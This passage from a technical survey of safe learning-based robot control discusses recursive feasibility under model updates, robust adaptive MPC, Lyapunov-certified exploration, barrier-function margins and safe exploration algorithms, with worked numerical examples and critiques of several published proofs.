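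The plan also has to end somewhere safe. If the planner checked only the steps within its horizon, the last step could bring a fast-moving arm too close to a wall to brake in time. The planner therefore requires the last planned state to lie in a terminal set, where a known controller keeps the machine safe indefinitely. For the gripper, this could be the set of positions within 40 mm of the target. Under u = −0.5x, a gripper in this set moves to within 20 mm of the target, and an error of at most 20 mm can push it no farther than 40 mm away, so it never leaves the set.

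Recursive feasibility follows from an argument that turns the current plan into a plan for the next step:

1. The controller applies the first input, and the model error leaves the gripper up to 20 mm from its planned position.
2. The candidate for the new plan reuses the remaining inputs, with the feedback steering back towards the old plan, and adds one input from the terminal controller.
3. One step ahead, the candidate is at most 10 mm from the old plan. The old plan kept 30 mm from the wall there, so the candidate keeps at least 20 mm, exactly what the new problem requires of its first step.
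4. Two steps ahead, the difference is at most 5 mm, so the candidate keeps at least 30 mm, again as required. Later steps work the same way, and the terminal controller covers the last one.

The candidate plan only has to show that the problem has a solution, and the planner can choose a better plan. Repeating the argument shows that the problem also has a solution at every later step.

### What a model update does to the proof

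The third step of this argument compares two plans made with the same model. Suppose the controller corrects its model between the two plans, and the correction shifts every one-step prediction by up to 5 mm. One step ahead, the candidate may now be 15 mm from the old plan. That could leave it only 15 mm from the wall, but the new problem requires 20 mm, so the planner may have no admissible plan. This can happen even if the correction made the model more accurate.

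One remedy is to tighten the constraints enough to leave room for future model corrections. The tightening has to increase from each step to the next by at least the candidate plan's deviation from the old plan. This deviation shrinks to zero with a fixed model, but settles at 10 mm with model corrections of 5 mm.

| Steps ahead | Tightening without feedback | With feedback, fixed model | With feedback and model updates |
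|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 mm | 20 mm | 20 mm |
| 2 | 40 mm | 30 mm | 35 mm |
| 3 | 60 mm | 35 mm | 48 mm |
| 5 | 100 mm | 39 mm | 69 mm |
| 25 | 500 mm | 40 mm | 270 mm |

Corrections of 5 mm per step therefore take up most of the 300 mm between the target and the wall, although each is only a quarter of the model error.

The other remedy is to restrict the updates. If each update only removes models from the controller's set of possible models, every motion possible after the update was also possible before it, so a plan that was safe for the larger set is still safe for the smaller one. However, the planner must still be able to represent the old plan after the update, which depends on how it chooses the nominal model, the one it uses for its central prediction.

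### Robust adaptive MPC with contraction metrics

Sasfi and colleagues use a shrinking set of this kind for nonlinear systems with constant unknown parameters θ and a bounded disturbance d:

ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u + G(x, u)θ + E(x)d.

Before operation, the engineer computes a contraction metric M and a feedback that make the system contract for every θ in the initial parameter set Θ₀ and every permitted d. During operation, the planner predicts a nominal trajectory z with input v and nominal parameters θ̄, together with the size s of the tube around it. The tube contains all states whose distance from z, measured with M, is at most s, and its size follows

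ṡ = −(λ − L)s + w(z, v).

Here w is the largest combined effect that the remaining parameter uncertainty and the disturbance can have at the planned state and input. L reduces the contraction rate because the model error varies across the tube.

The fixed-width tube from the section on contraction uses the largest w that can occur anywhere. For λ − L = 2, with w = 0.1 in gentle flight and 0.4 in hard manoeuvres, this tube has size 0.2 throughout. The variable tube settles at 0.05 while the plan stays gentle. The planner can therefore choose between an aggressive path with a wide tube and a gentle path with a narrow one.

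Each limit h_j(z, v) ≥ 0 becomes h_j(z, v) ≥ c_j·s. The constant c_j bounds how much the limit can change across the tube, including the part of the input range that the feedback needs. This condition also keeps the shortest path between the planned and real states within the limits, so the contraction inequality has to hold only where the constraints allow the system to go. Most earlier results required it to hold everywhere.

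At each sampling time, the controller intersects the parameter set with the values that fit the latest measurement, solves the planning problem, and applies the feedback around the new plan until the next sample. Unusually, the planner chooses θ̄ as well as the inputs. Several earlier methods instead place θ̄ at the centre of the current parameter set, which gives a small tube but restricts the proof of recursive feasibility to parameter sets of simple shape, such as hypercubes or balls.

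The shape of the set that bounds the parameters matters. Suppose two parameters each lie between −1 and 1, and a measurement shows that the first is at least 0.5. A square that covers the remaining values still needs sides of length 2, because the second parameter can be anywhere between −1 and 1. If the controller centres this square on the remaining values, the square extends to 1.75 in the first parameter, which the old plan did not allow for. Keeping the old square preserves the proof but leaves the measurement unused.

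Sasfi and colleagues' planner can use the exact remaining parameter set and keep the old θ̄ if changing it would cause trouble. The proof then works as it does for a fixed model. The real state at the next sample lies inside the old tube, so the new tube can start no larger than the old one was at that time. A smaller parameter set cannot make the new tube grow faster. The new tube therefore stays inside the old one, and the old inputs still satisfy every constraint.

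It is enough for the plan to end at a steady state, such as hovering, where the tube has stopped growing and still fits within the limits. Sasfi and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, if the first planning problem has a solution, all later ones do too, and the real system always respects its constraints. The plans converge to the desired steady state for the chosen θ̄, and the real state ends up in a tube around it. These guarantees do not require the controller to identify θ, and the planning objective does not reward gathering information.

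A simulation tested the method on a planar quadrotor that had to fly between round obstacles in wind. The uncertain parameter θ was the inverse of the mass, known to within ±1%, and its true value was at the edge of that range. With this much uncertainty, the controller could not find a safe plan through the narrower gap, so it first planned a detour through the wider one. The first measurement shrank the set of possible values of θ by 42%, and the adaptive controller then found a safe plan through the narrower gap. A version that kept the original set continued with the detour.

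Sasfi and colleagues compared a tube of variable width with one of fixed width. The fixed-width method had no solution until they halved the mass uncertainty and extended the horizon from 25 to 35 steps. Even then, the vehicle flew around the obstacles, whereas with the variable tube it flew between them. A standard linear design, based on the dynamics near hover, would have needed to tighten the constraints by more than 100 m by the end of the horizon.

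One solver iteration took 60 ms for the adaptive planner, 55 ms without adaptation, 9 ms with a fixed-width tube and 4 ms for ordinary MPC. Adaptation adds little, and most of the time goes to predicting the tube. The sampling time was 150 ms, so the adaptive planner can complete only two iterations between samples, which is unlikely to be enough for such a nonlinear problem. A simpler integration of the tube equation cut the iteration time without adaptation to 20 ms, with an error in the tube size below 5%.

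The ±1% uncertainty is a more serious limit. Sasfi and colleagues say the planner would find no solution among these obstacles if the uncertainty were significantly larger, but a robot arm that picks up an unknown load can face a change many times larger. The simulation also enforced the constraints only at the sampling times, between which a quadrotor flying at 2 m/s covers 0.3 m, so it did not have the continuous protection that the theorem describes.

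### Learning inside a certified region of attraction

Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid online planning altogether. They certify a controller π with a Lyapunov function V before using it, collect data only within the certified region, and then certify a better controller. A Gaussian process supplies a predicted next state μ(x, u) and a bound e(x, u) on its error. If L_V is the steepest slope of V, then after one step V is at most

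V̄(x, u) = V(μ(x, u)) + L_V·e(x, u).

The controller is stable on a region V ≤ c if V̄(x, π(x)) is below V(x) at every state in it except the target. A computer can't check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and requires a larger decrease:

V̄(x, π(x)) < V(x) − L_Δ·τ, with L_Δ = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_V.

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L_f and L_π bound the slopes of the dynamics and the controller. The extra decrease covers the states between grid points.

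For the system x_next = x + u with u = −0.5x, V = |x| and τ = 0.02, the constant L_Δ is 2.5 and V̄ must be at least 0.05 below V. At x = 0.4, the predicted next state is 0.2. With an error bound of 0.1, V̄ is 0.3, so this state passes. At x = 0.6, further from the data, the error bound might be 0.3, which makes V̄ 0.6, so the state fails. If new data reduce that bound to 0.15, V̄ drops to 0.45 and the state passes. The region can then expand to 0.6, provided all grid points in between also pass.

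States within 0.1 of the target always fail this test, even with a perfect model, because V is too small there to fall by 0.05. The method therefore needs an initial controller that already works in that region.

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It adjusts the controller, a neural network, to reduce the predicted cost, with a penalty where V̄ does not fall far enough.
2. It finds the largest c for which every grid point in the region V ≤ c passes the test.
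3. It lists the pairs of state and input that start in this region and have V̄ ≤ c, so that the next state is also in the region.
4. It picks the pair with the widest confidence interval, uses the current controller to drive the system there, applies the input and records the result.
5. It updates the Gaussian process with the new measurement.

An exploratory input may increase V as long as V stays below c. For example, if the certified region is |x| ≤ 0.4, the algorithm may try an input at x = 0.1 that could take the system as far as x = 0.38. The certified controller then brings it back.

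Model updates do not invalidate this certificate if the original error bounds were correct. In the theoretical version, the algorithm intersects each new confidence interval with the previous ones, so a pair that was safe to try remains so. If a new controller has a smaller certified region, the algorithm can return to the previous controller. The calculations can take as long as needed, because the current controller stays safe in the meantime.

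Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction and no measurement takes the system out of it. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm also explores at least as far as an idealised learner that starts from the same safe set and is given the next value of V to within a chosen accuracy. The second result assumes the system can reach every state in the region where a measurement would be useful, which they acknowledge is not always true in practice.

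In one experiment, a simulated pendulum had a motor too weak to lift it back upright once it had tilted past a certain angle. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the controller pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the region certified as stable was much larger and still lay inside the true stable region, and the pendulum deviated much less while returning to upright.

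In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used confidence intervals of two standard deviations, because the theorem's intervals are so wide that learning would have been slow. They point out that this gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately, not for all states at once. But the region is certified only if the test is right at every grid point, so the theorem does not guarantee the experiment's safety, and the pendulum never falling is only experimental evidence for it.

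The grid limits the method to small systems, as it does in the search for a contraction metric. With 100 points per axis, a pendulum needs 10,000 points and a three-joint arm needs 10¹². Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where the test needs it. For an arm among obstacles, the certified region would also have to fit inside the safe set, which rules out many useful motions.

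### ASACK's tightened barrier condition

ASACK changes its model at every control step and keeps no shrinking set of possible models. Its planner adds a margin to the barrier condition at each predicted state x̂_i:

h(x̂_{i+1}) ≥ (1 − α)h(x̂_i) + L_h·δ,

where L_h bounds the slope of h. If the real next state is within δ of the predicted one, the real value of h is lower than predicted by at most L_h·δ. The extra term cancels this loss, and the real system satisfies the original barrier condition. This argument is correct for a single step, whatever method produced the model, as long as δ really covers the error.

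For a round obstacle, Sah and colleagues define h as the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the square of the safe distance, so the slope of h is twice the distance from the centre. A single constant L_h for a workspace that extends 2 m from the obstacle would have to be at least 4. They suggest using the local value instead, about 0.6 at a distance of 0.3 m, which makes the margin near the obstacle less than a sixth as large without weakening the argument.

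Theorem 4 states that, under the complete controller, the planning problem always has a solution, the robot never leaves the safe set, and the lifted state stays bounded. The theorem relies on the analytical error bound, which requires the parameter error to contract at every step, and a window of ten samples cannot provide that contraction. Even if the error did contract at every step, the theorem would not cover the controller that Sah and colleagues ran.

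The safety part of the proof uses the analytical bound as δ, while the controller uses the smaller value from conformal prediction. Suppose the analytical bound is 50 mm, the conformal value is 4 mm, and the robot is 100 mm from a wall with α = 0.1. The planner then ensures a predicted distance of at least 94 mm. Subtracting the analytical bound leaves a guaranteed real distance of 44 mm after one step, and after two steps the guaranteed distance is below zero. Theorem 4 does not show that the real errors stay under 4 mm, although they may well do so.

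Sah and colleagues acknowledge that they use the analytical bound only in the theory and that the implemented controller relies on their conformal theorem. They also note that using the larger of the two values would give a stronger guarantee but could again leave the planner without a solution in tight spaces.

### The gap in the feasibility proof

The proof of recursive feasibility has a problem even if δ is valid, because ASACK applies the same tightening at every step of the horizon. Suppose the gripper's planner always requires 20 mm from the wall, and the old plan uses exactly that distance two steps ahead. At the next control step, the candidate plan may be 10 mm closer to the wall at that point, which leaves only 10 mm. The candidate doesn't hit the wall, but it violates the constraint in the new planning problem, which still requires 20 mm.

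The proof shows only that the candidate plan stays inside the original set of allowed states, but recursive feasibility requires it to stay inside the tightened set. Another admissible plan may exist, but the proof does not provide one. The proof has a similar gap for the barrier condition, where it includes a tightening to account for the disturbance but does not show that any margin remains for the next optimization problem. A tightening that grows along the horizon would supply that margin.

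The conformal value δ adds another difficulty because it can rise. If a large prediction error enters the window and δ goes from 2 mm to 4 mm, the next optimization problem requires more distance than the old plan was designed to keep. Sasfi and colleagues' proof relies on the uncertainty never increasing.

Sah and colleagues try to account for the changing model by bounding the change in the parameter matrix during one update by ηĒv_max√w and adding its effect to the tightening. Here η is the step size, Ē the bound on the parameter error, v_max the length of the longest regressor and w the number of samples in the window. As printed, this bound is too small. With η = 0.05 and ten equally weighted samples of the same unit-length regressor, an update removes half of the error along that regressor, but the formula allows a change of only 16%. The factor should be ηwv_max² instead of ηv_max√w.

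The proof also applies this correction only to the first state of the candidate plan. But the changed model affects every later prediction too, so the differences build up along the horizon, as in the gripper example.

The argument also assumes a terminal set and a terminal cost, but ASACK's planning problem as printed contains neither. The boundedness result assumes that the planned lifted state decays exponentially to zero. If the true system does not drift, the theorem then implies that the real lifted state also goes to zero. But a planner that rewards information can move a robot away from its target, so the decay assumption is unjustified while the robot is still exploring.

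In practice, Sah and colleagues let the planner violate the barrier conditions, with a penalty, so that the solver can still return a plan in narrow passages. These soft constraints make a solution much easier to find, but it may not satisfy the condition on which the safety proof depends. Sah and colleagues say that their guarantee fails at any step where this happens.

They describe a separate hard constraint, h(x) ≥ 0 for static obstacles, as the primary protection against collisions. As stated, the constraint is not tightened, so the planner can place the predicted state exactly on the boundary, where any error towards the obstacle takes the robot out of the safe set. The constraint also does not cover moving obstacles, such as the second quadrotor in one of their simulations.

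### Moving the boundary to infinity

A planner can fail to find a plan, but a feedback rule with a formula for its input cannot. Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026), in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets*, derive such a rule by changing coordinates. They choose a centre x_c inside the safe set and define

χ(x) = (x − x_c)/h(x).

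As the state approaches the boundary, h goes to zero and χ goes to infinity, so keeping χ bounded keeps the state inside the safe set. For example, if the safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, with h = 1 − x² and its centre at zero, then χ is 0.67 at x = 0.5, 4.7 at x = 0.9 and 50 at x = 0.99.

The system has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where g is known and a Gaussian process learns f. The controller cancels the learned part of f and pulls χ towards zero at rate λ, while an external command v can steer the system. The remaining model error is more dangerous near the boundary, where a small change in x produces a large change in χ. The controller adds a feedback term that grows there to counteract this error.

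Sangeerth and colleagues prove two properties under explicit conditions on the gains. First, the set where |χ| ≤ M is forward invariant. Second, two trajectories in this set that receive the same command converge exponentially, with distance measured in the new coordinates. If the commands differ, the remaining distance is at most proportional to the difference. This second property is called incremental input-to-state stability and is closely related to contraction.

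The convergence result requires a bound on the slope of the model error as well as on its size. An earlier design bounded the errors of the two trajectories separately, so it could only guarantee that the trajectories would come within a fixed distance of each other. Sangeerth and colleagues derive a slope bound from the same Gaussian process, so the difference between the two errors shrinks to zero as the trajectories converge. The proof therefore holds for the real system as well as the model.

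The first test was a simulated Van der Pol oscillator with a five-lobed safe set that contained no natural resting point. The Gaussian process learned from 1,500 noisy samples, and the guarantee held with a probability of at least 99.8%. Two trajectories that started in different lobes stayed in the safe set and converged. The whole design took 19 seconds. An earlier neural controller took about 21 minutes to train, and its stability conditions failed on about a third of the test samples. A simulated predator–prey system gave similar results with slightly different commands for the two trajectories.

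The approach suits few robots, however. It requires at least as many inputs as state variables, so that the controller can push the state in every direction directly. A torque-driven arm does not meet this requirement, because torque changes the joint speeds directly but the joint angles only through the speeds. The safe set must also be star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from the centre to any safe state stays inside the set. An obstacle in the middle of the workspace violates this condition. The theorem also does not limit how large the input can be.

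The controller also does not learn while it runs. The engineers collect all 1,500 samples from the safe set beforehand, and the paper does not explain how to collect them safely on a real machine. The bound on the function norm came from the simulation model, which would not be available for an unknown system.

Online updates would still suit this design better than they suit a planner, because there would be no old plan for an update to invalidate. The set |χ| ≤ M depends on the safe set and the choice of M, but not on the learned model, so a controller could replace its model while running and remain inside the same set, as long as each new model had a valid error bound and the gains satisfied the conditions for that model.

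## What exploration costs in safety margin and what it gains

An informative input usually requires a larger safety margin around the next state, but the planner can use smaller margins at later steps once the resulting measurement has improved the model. We can calculate both the increase and the later reduction for a system with one unknown parameter. In this section, "contraction" means state contraction.

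### The price of one measurement

Suppose x⁺ = θx + u + w, where the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in magnitude and the engineers know θ to within ±0.2. The controller knows u, so once it measures the next state exactly, it can calculate θ to within ±0.1/|x|. Before the measurement, its prediction of that state may be off by up to 0.2|x| + 0.1.

| State x | Prediction error before measuring | θ after measuring | Prediction error at x afterwards |
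|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | ±0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | ±0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | ±0.05 | 0.2 |

At x = 0.5, the measurement may leave θ as uncertain as before. It can still help by luck: if θ is at the top of its range and w is +0.1, only one value of θ fits both the measurement and the original range. At x = 2, the measurement cuts the range of θ to a quarter, but the planner needs 0.5 of free space around its target state before the measurement, compared with 0.2 afterwards.

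To be sure of narrowing the range of θ by a factor κ, the controller has to accept a prediction error of (κ + 1) × 0.1, whatever the original range was. Narrowing it by a factor of 4 in one step means accepting an error of 0.5, but narrowing it by a factor of 2 twice means accepting only 0.3 each time. The controller measures first at x = 1, which gives θ to within ±0.1, and then at x = 2, where the prediction error is now 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Exploring outward in stages therefore needs less safety margin to learn θ equally precisely. This is a good argument for methods like that of Berkenkamp and colleagues, which expand a certified region step by step.

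A controller can also take more measurements instead of using more safety margin. If the disturbances are independent and uniformly distributed, seven measurements at x = 0.5 narrow the range of possible θ, on average, at least as much as one measurement at x = 2 is guaranteed to, and the planner never needs more than 0.2 of free space. But if the disturbance w is always +0.1, like a steady wind, repeating the measurement doesn't narrow the range any further.

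The robot needs this margin around the state it is heading for, which can be far from the state where it measures. Suppose its task is to hold x = 2, with a wall at 2.4. It can't do this yet, because the next state could be 2.5. But it can visit x = 2 briefly, take a measurement there, and aim for zero with its next input, which lands it safely between −0.5 and 0.5. With θ now known to within ±0.05, the robot can return to x = 2 and stay there.

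### How a barrier multiplies the error

ASACK's tightened barrier condition turns a prediction error δ into a much larger distance. It requires h(x̂_next) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) + Lδ, where L bounds the slope of h. For a robot that stays still, h(x̂_next) equals h(x), so the condition becomes

h(x) ≥ Lδ/α.

With L = 1 and α = 0.1, an error of 4 mm requires 40 mm of clearance, and one of 1 mm requires 10 mm. At 20 mm from the wall, an error of 4 mm forces the planner to move the robot away, to a predicted distance of at least 22 mm. A gripper can't hold a part 25 mm from a fixture until the error bound falls to 2.5 mm.

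Most of this clearance comes from the choice of α. With α = 0.5, an error of 4 mm requires only 8 mm of clearance, even without learning, but the robot may then use up half of its remaining distance in one step instead of a tenth. An engineer whose robot must work close to obstacles should probably reconsider α before adding exploration.

A trial movement that raises the error bound from 4 to 6 mm raises the required clearance from 40 to 60 mm. Open space is therefore the best place for such a movement, provided that what the robot learns there also applies near the obstacle. In the one-parameter example it does, because θ is the same everywhere. A Gaussian process gives little information far from its data, so the robot may have to collect measurements close to where it will work. In ASACK, a large prediction error also stays in the calibration window and can keep δ high for several steps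 after the trial.

### Adding information to the objective

The simplest way to manage the trade-off is to subtract β times an information score from the task cost, as ASACK does. Suppose the robot's target is x = 0 and the task cost is x². Let the score be ln(2|x|) when |x| is at least 0.5, and zero otherwise. This is the logarithm of the factor by which a measurement at x is guaranteed to narrow the range of possible values of θ. When the score is nonzero, the planner's objective to minimise is x² − β ln(2|x|).

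If β is below 1.36, the best plan is to stay at zero. Just above that value, the best measuring point jumps to 0.82. It reaches 2 at β = 8. At β = 18 it would reach 3, which is beyond the wall at 2.4, so the safety constraint limits how far the robot goes. The calculation doesn't include how accurately θ must be known for the task, so the planner may keep sending the robot out after θ is known well enough.

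Exploration of this kind can't override the constraints, and the formal guarantee is the same for every β. But in practice, a robot that stays at zero is 2.4 from the wall and will stay safe even if δ is badly underestimated. With a large β, the same robot moves right up to the constraint, where its safety depends on δ being correct.

### Exploring first and performing the task later

Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, avoid the weight β by keeping exploration and the task apart. Their method, SEELS, repeats the following steps:

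1. It looks for a plan that reaches the goal and stays safe for every model that fits the data and every possible disturbance. If it finds one, the robot carries it out.
2. Otherwise, it looks for the most informative plan that is safe for all these models and ends in a known safe set X₀, where a simple controller can keep the robot indefinitely.
3. The robot carries out this plan, and the controller updates the model.

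In the example, X₀ could be the interval |x| ≤ 0.6, because feedback based on the middle value of θ brings any state in that interval to within 0.22 of zero. The trip to x = 2 and back then counts as exploration. If the robot starts at the edge of X₀, it may overshoot to 2.22, but it stops short of the wall and returns to within 0.55 of zero. After one such trip, it can hold x = 2.

The model adds a learned correction to known equations of motion. A neural network computes a vector of features φ from the state and input, and the correction is a weighted sum of these features. Before deployment, the network trains on data from many versions of the system, such as a robot with payloads of different mass. During operation, Bayesian linear regression updates only the weights in this sum and also produces an ellipsoid of plausible weights.

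The information gained from one measurement is ½ log(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), added up over the state variables, where Λ grows with every measurement already taken. This score falls once the data cover a direction, unlike ASACK's. Along a plan, SEELS adds the scores without updating Λ, so it overvalues repetition. If φᵀΛ⁻¹φ = 1, it counts two identical measurements as 0.69, but together they are worth only 0.55. (As printed, the exploration objective also maximises the task cost, such as fuel use, which is presumably a sign error.)

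Lew and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ (where δ is the permitted risk), the robot satisfies all constraints for the entire run, however long it lasts. The proof depends on a single event, that the ellipsoids contain the true weights at all times, so the risk doesn't add up over steps as it does in ASACK's guarantee. The proof also covers the case where an obstacle blocks the only route to the goal and the robot keeps exploring forever.

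The theorem requires that the features can reproduce the true dynamics exactly, that the initial ellipsoid is large enough, and that the disturbances are bounded. The first two conditions depend on the training data, and Lew and colleagues suggest testing them on held-out data before deployment. If a payload behaves unlike any in the training data, the guarantee has no basis. Lew and colleagues also approximate the sets of reachable states by sampling, whereas the theorem assumes the exact sets.

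SEELS also doesn't guarantee that the robot learns anything. An exploration plan always exists because the robot can stay in X₀ for one step under its simple controller, but that step may be uninformative. The theorem guarantees that the robot reaches its goal if a safe plan for getting there eventually exists. Lew and colleagues report that such a plan eventually existed in their experiments whenever the task was possible with a perfect model. Prajapat and colleagues object that the analysis assumes such a plan will exist.

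### Exploring where the tube fits

Sun, Khojasteh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware Safe Exploratory Planning using Gaussian Process and Neural Control Contraction Metric*, use the contraction tube to decide where a vehicle may explore. The obstacles' locations are known, but the ground's effect on the vehicle's motion is not. Friction may differ between sand and grass, for example, and there are pools the vehicle has to avoid. The dynamics are ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u + d(x), where d is unknown and a Gaussian process estimates it from measurements along the vehicle's path.

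If the estimate is off by at most ψ, replacing D with ψ in the earlier tube formula gives the radius E of the tube around the planned path. The planner enlarges every obstacle by E and looks for a path through the remaining space. With m̄/m = 4 and λ = 2, E equals ψ. The vehicle can then pass through a 0.5 m gap between two pools at ψ = 0.2 but not at ψ = 0.3, since the path down the middle needs E below 0.25 m. The error bound only has to hold in a ball around the vehicle, as long as the vehicle stays inside that ball, so the vehicle can start with local knowledge and extend it outward. Exploration ends when the error is below a chosen threshold throughout the free space.

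Sun and colleagues derive how many measurements are enough to reduce the error to ψ everywhere in the ball. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving ψ takes at least 16 times as many measurements with two state variables and 256 times as many with four. The theorem assumes that the vehicle can sample every part of the ball with some minimum probability, which is impossible if, for example, part of the ball is a pool. Their algorithm instead calculates ψ from the largest standard deviation that the Gaussian process predicts in the ball, which they describe as a practical heuristic.

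A better estimate of d also changes the model for which the contraction inequality was certified. Sun and colleagues train the metric and controller (both neural networks) to satisfy the inequality with a margin, so small updates don't require retraining. How much an update matters depends partly on its slope. With M = 1 and a margin of 0.5, for instance, the certificate holds as long as the slope of the change in d stays below 0.25. They check whether the certificate holds at random sample points and use a limit on the slope to cover the states in between.

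In tests with a ground vehicle, the method explored faster and with fewer collisions than a version with a fixed, hand-set error bound. Fewer collisions is a weaker result than the safety guarantee would suggest. The guarantee assumes that d is a random sample from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, which may not be true of real ground, especially where sand meets grass.

### Exploring only as far as the goal requires

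The robot in the example can hold x = 2 with a wall at 2.4 if it knows θ to within ±0.1 rather than ±0.05, because feedback then keeps it within 0.34 of its target. A measurement at x = 1 is therefore enough, at a cost of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Two algorithms from ETH Zurich, SageMPC and SageDynX, apply this idea to nonlinear systems and limit how long exploration can take.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, consider a robot whose dynamics are known exactly but whose surroundings contain obstacles at unknown locations. The robot takes noisy measurements of a function q, which is negative inside obstacles, and a Gaussian process gives lower and upper bounds on q everywhere. The robot may go where the lower bound is at least zero, while a negative upper bound means there is an obstacle.

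SageMPC compares the best goal state that is certainly safe with the best one that may be safe. If the certainly safe goal is at least as good, exploration stops, because learning more could not lead to a better goal. Otherwise, the robot measures q as close as it can get to the possibly safe goal, at a point where the bounds on q are still at least ε apart. Each plan must include a safe path back to a known safe set. The robot rarely uses this path, because the controller replans from the current position after every measurement.

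Every measurement is taken where the bounds are at least ε apart, and the total information available about a smooth function grows slowly. The number of measurements n therefore satisfies

n ≤ Cβ_nγ_n/ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²).

Here σ is the noise level, β_n is the confidence factor of the Gaussian process, and γ_n is the most information that n measurements can provide. With σ = ε = 0.1, γ_n = 10, a norm bound of 2 and a 1% risk, the limit is about 22,000 measurements. Actual runs can need far fewer. In one simulated environment with a large obstacle, a car took 146 measurements, even though it had to explore almost everything to reach its goal.

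The guarantee covers every state that the robot can safely reach and return from, up to an accuracy of ε. In four simulated runs in each of ten random environments, the robot explored all of this space without a violation. But these experiments used a fixed confidence factor of 3 instead of the theorem's value, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Prajapat and colleagues' SageDynX (2025) deals with the harder case of unknown dynamics, where the robot can't be sure of reaching an informative state. The planner looks for a plan that is safe under every plausible model and reaches an informative state under at least one. If the robot reaches that state, it takes a measurement there. If it doesn't, that model must have been inaccurate at some point along the way, and the robot has measured that point too.

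For this argument to work, the planned state has to be more uncertain than the measurement the planner wants to guarantee. To be sure of a measurement where the model's uncertainty is at least ε_c, the planner must aim for an uncertainty of

ε_d = ε_c + L_w(1 + q + … + q^(H−1))(ε_c + η̄), with q = L + L_w,

where H is the planning horizon, η̄ the largest disturbance, L a bound on the slope of the closed loop and L_w a bound on the slope of the uncertainty. With L = 0.9, L_w = 0.2, ε_c = 0.01 and no disturbance, ε_d is 0.04 for a horizon of 10 steps and 0.21 for 25 steps. A disturbance of 0.01 raises the second value to 0.40. Exploration can stop once no reachable state is more uncertain than ε_d, so a long horizon can leave the model much less accurate than ε_c suggests.

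Prajapat and colleagues' assumptions include a known bound on the RKHS norm and a model that is already accurate inside the initial safe set. Under these assumptions, they prove that the robot stays safe throughout exploration with high probability, finishes exploring in finite time, and ends up with a controller close to the best one that safe exploration could find. They also prove a lower bound on the number of measurements any algorithm needs, and say that SageDynX matches it up to logarithmic factors for a common kernel. Those factors can be large. With six state variables and an accuracy ε of 0.01, ln(1/ε) is 4.6. The upper and lower bounds contain the 12th and 3rd powers of this number, so they differ by a factor of about 900,000, ignoring constants.

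The simulations are more useful for judging how much early exploration hurts performance. A drone had to follow a heart-shaped path and a car a racetrack, and the score was the accumulated deviation from a controller that knew the dynamics. SageDynX's deviation was about a tenth that of a controller that never learned, and also about a tenth that of one that explored first, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car. The second comparison doesn't show that SageDynX beats SEELS, because SEELS would have stopped exploring as soon as it found a safe plan for the task.

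### When no safe experiment can help

Some knowledge is out of reach for any safe controller. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can turn only anticlockwise, with an obstacle somewhere on its path. By the time it is close enough to detect the obstacle, it can't turn back. In their 2025 paper, they point out that safe policies can also be disconnected from one another. For instance, a vehicle could stop before a ditch or jump over it at high speed, but at any speed in between it would fall in. A learner that increases its speed gradually will never discover the jump, and their guarantee doesn't cover such policies.

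*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) defines safe learning precisely enough to prove when it can't be done. The learner knows a safe region and a set of candidate systems that includes the true one. It repeatedly chooses a starting state and observes the trajectory over the next T steps. A starting state is allowed only if its trajectory stays in the safe region under every candidate that still fits the data.

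For linear systems x⁺ = Ax with n state variables and T = 1, the algorithm uses linear programming to find the allowed starting states. It measures the next state from one of them, discards the candidates for A that don't fit the result, and looks for another allowed state that isn't a linear combination of those already measured. After at most n exact measurements, it has either found A or run out of such states. If it has run out, safe learning is impossible, because the outcome from every remaining allowed state can be calculated from earlier measurements and so adds no information about A.

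The order of the measurements doesn't matter. Each one removes candidates, which can only add to the allowed states, so a poor starting point can't make the algorithm miss states it could otherwise allow.

Suppose a system follows x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + bx₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂, and both states must stay between −1 and 1. The learner can only get information about b by starting with x₂ ≠ 0. If b could be any number, every such start might send x₁ out of the safe region, so safe learning is impossible. If the engineers know that b is between −100 and 100, the learner can safely start at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.01 and find b from a single exact measurement.

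With exact measurements, even a very rough bound can be enough, because the learner can make its experiment as small as necessary. This no longer works when there are disturbances. If a disturbance of up to 0.5 also acts on x₁, the largest safe experiment from x₁ = 0 is x₂ = 0.005, and its result determines b only to within ±100. As in the earlier rule, a single measurement is sure to help only if there is room for more than twice the disturbance.

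Ahmadi and colleagues also study longer trajectories and nonlinear systems. They assume that the learner can place the system in any allowed state, which suits a simulator or a laboratory test better than a robot that has to travel to that state.

### The need for a safe place to start

Nearly all of these methods need something known to be safe before learning begins. SEELS needs a set X₀ and a controller that keeps the robot there for all possible parameters. SageDynX also requires that the robot can move between any two states in its safe set under every plausible model. Sun and colleagues' method needs an error bound around the vehicle's starting position. Brogat-Motte and colleagues' method for controlled stochastic dynamics (NeurIPS 2025) starts from a set of safe controls instead of safe states, and after training, its learned model can be used to check the safety of any proposed control.

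How hard it is to guarantee a return to a safe state depends on the machine. A car can treat every stopped position in known free space as safe, so the return path in SageMPC's simulations could be braking. Mechanical brakes could do the same for a robot arm, whatever load it is holding. A drone can't rely on brakes, because even hovering requires a controller that works with the unknown load.

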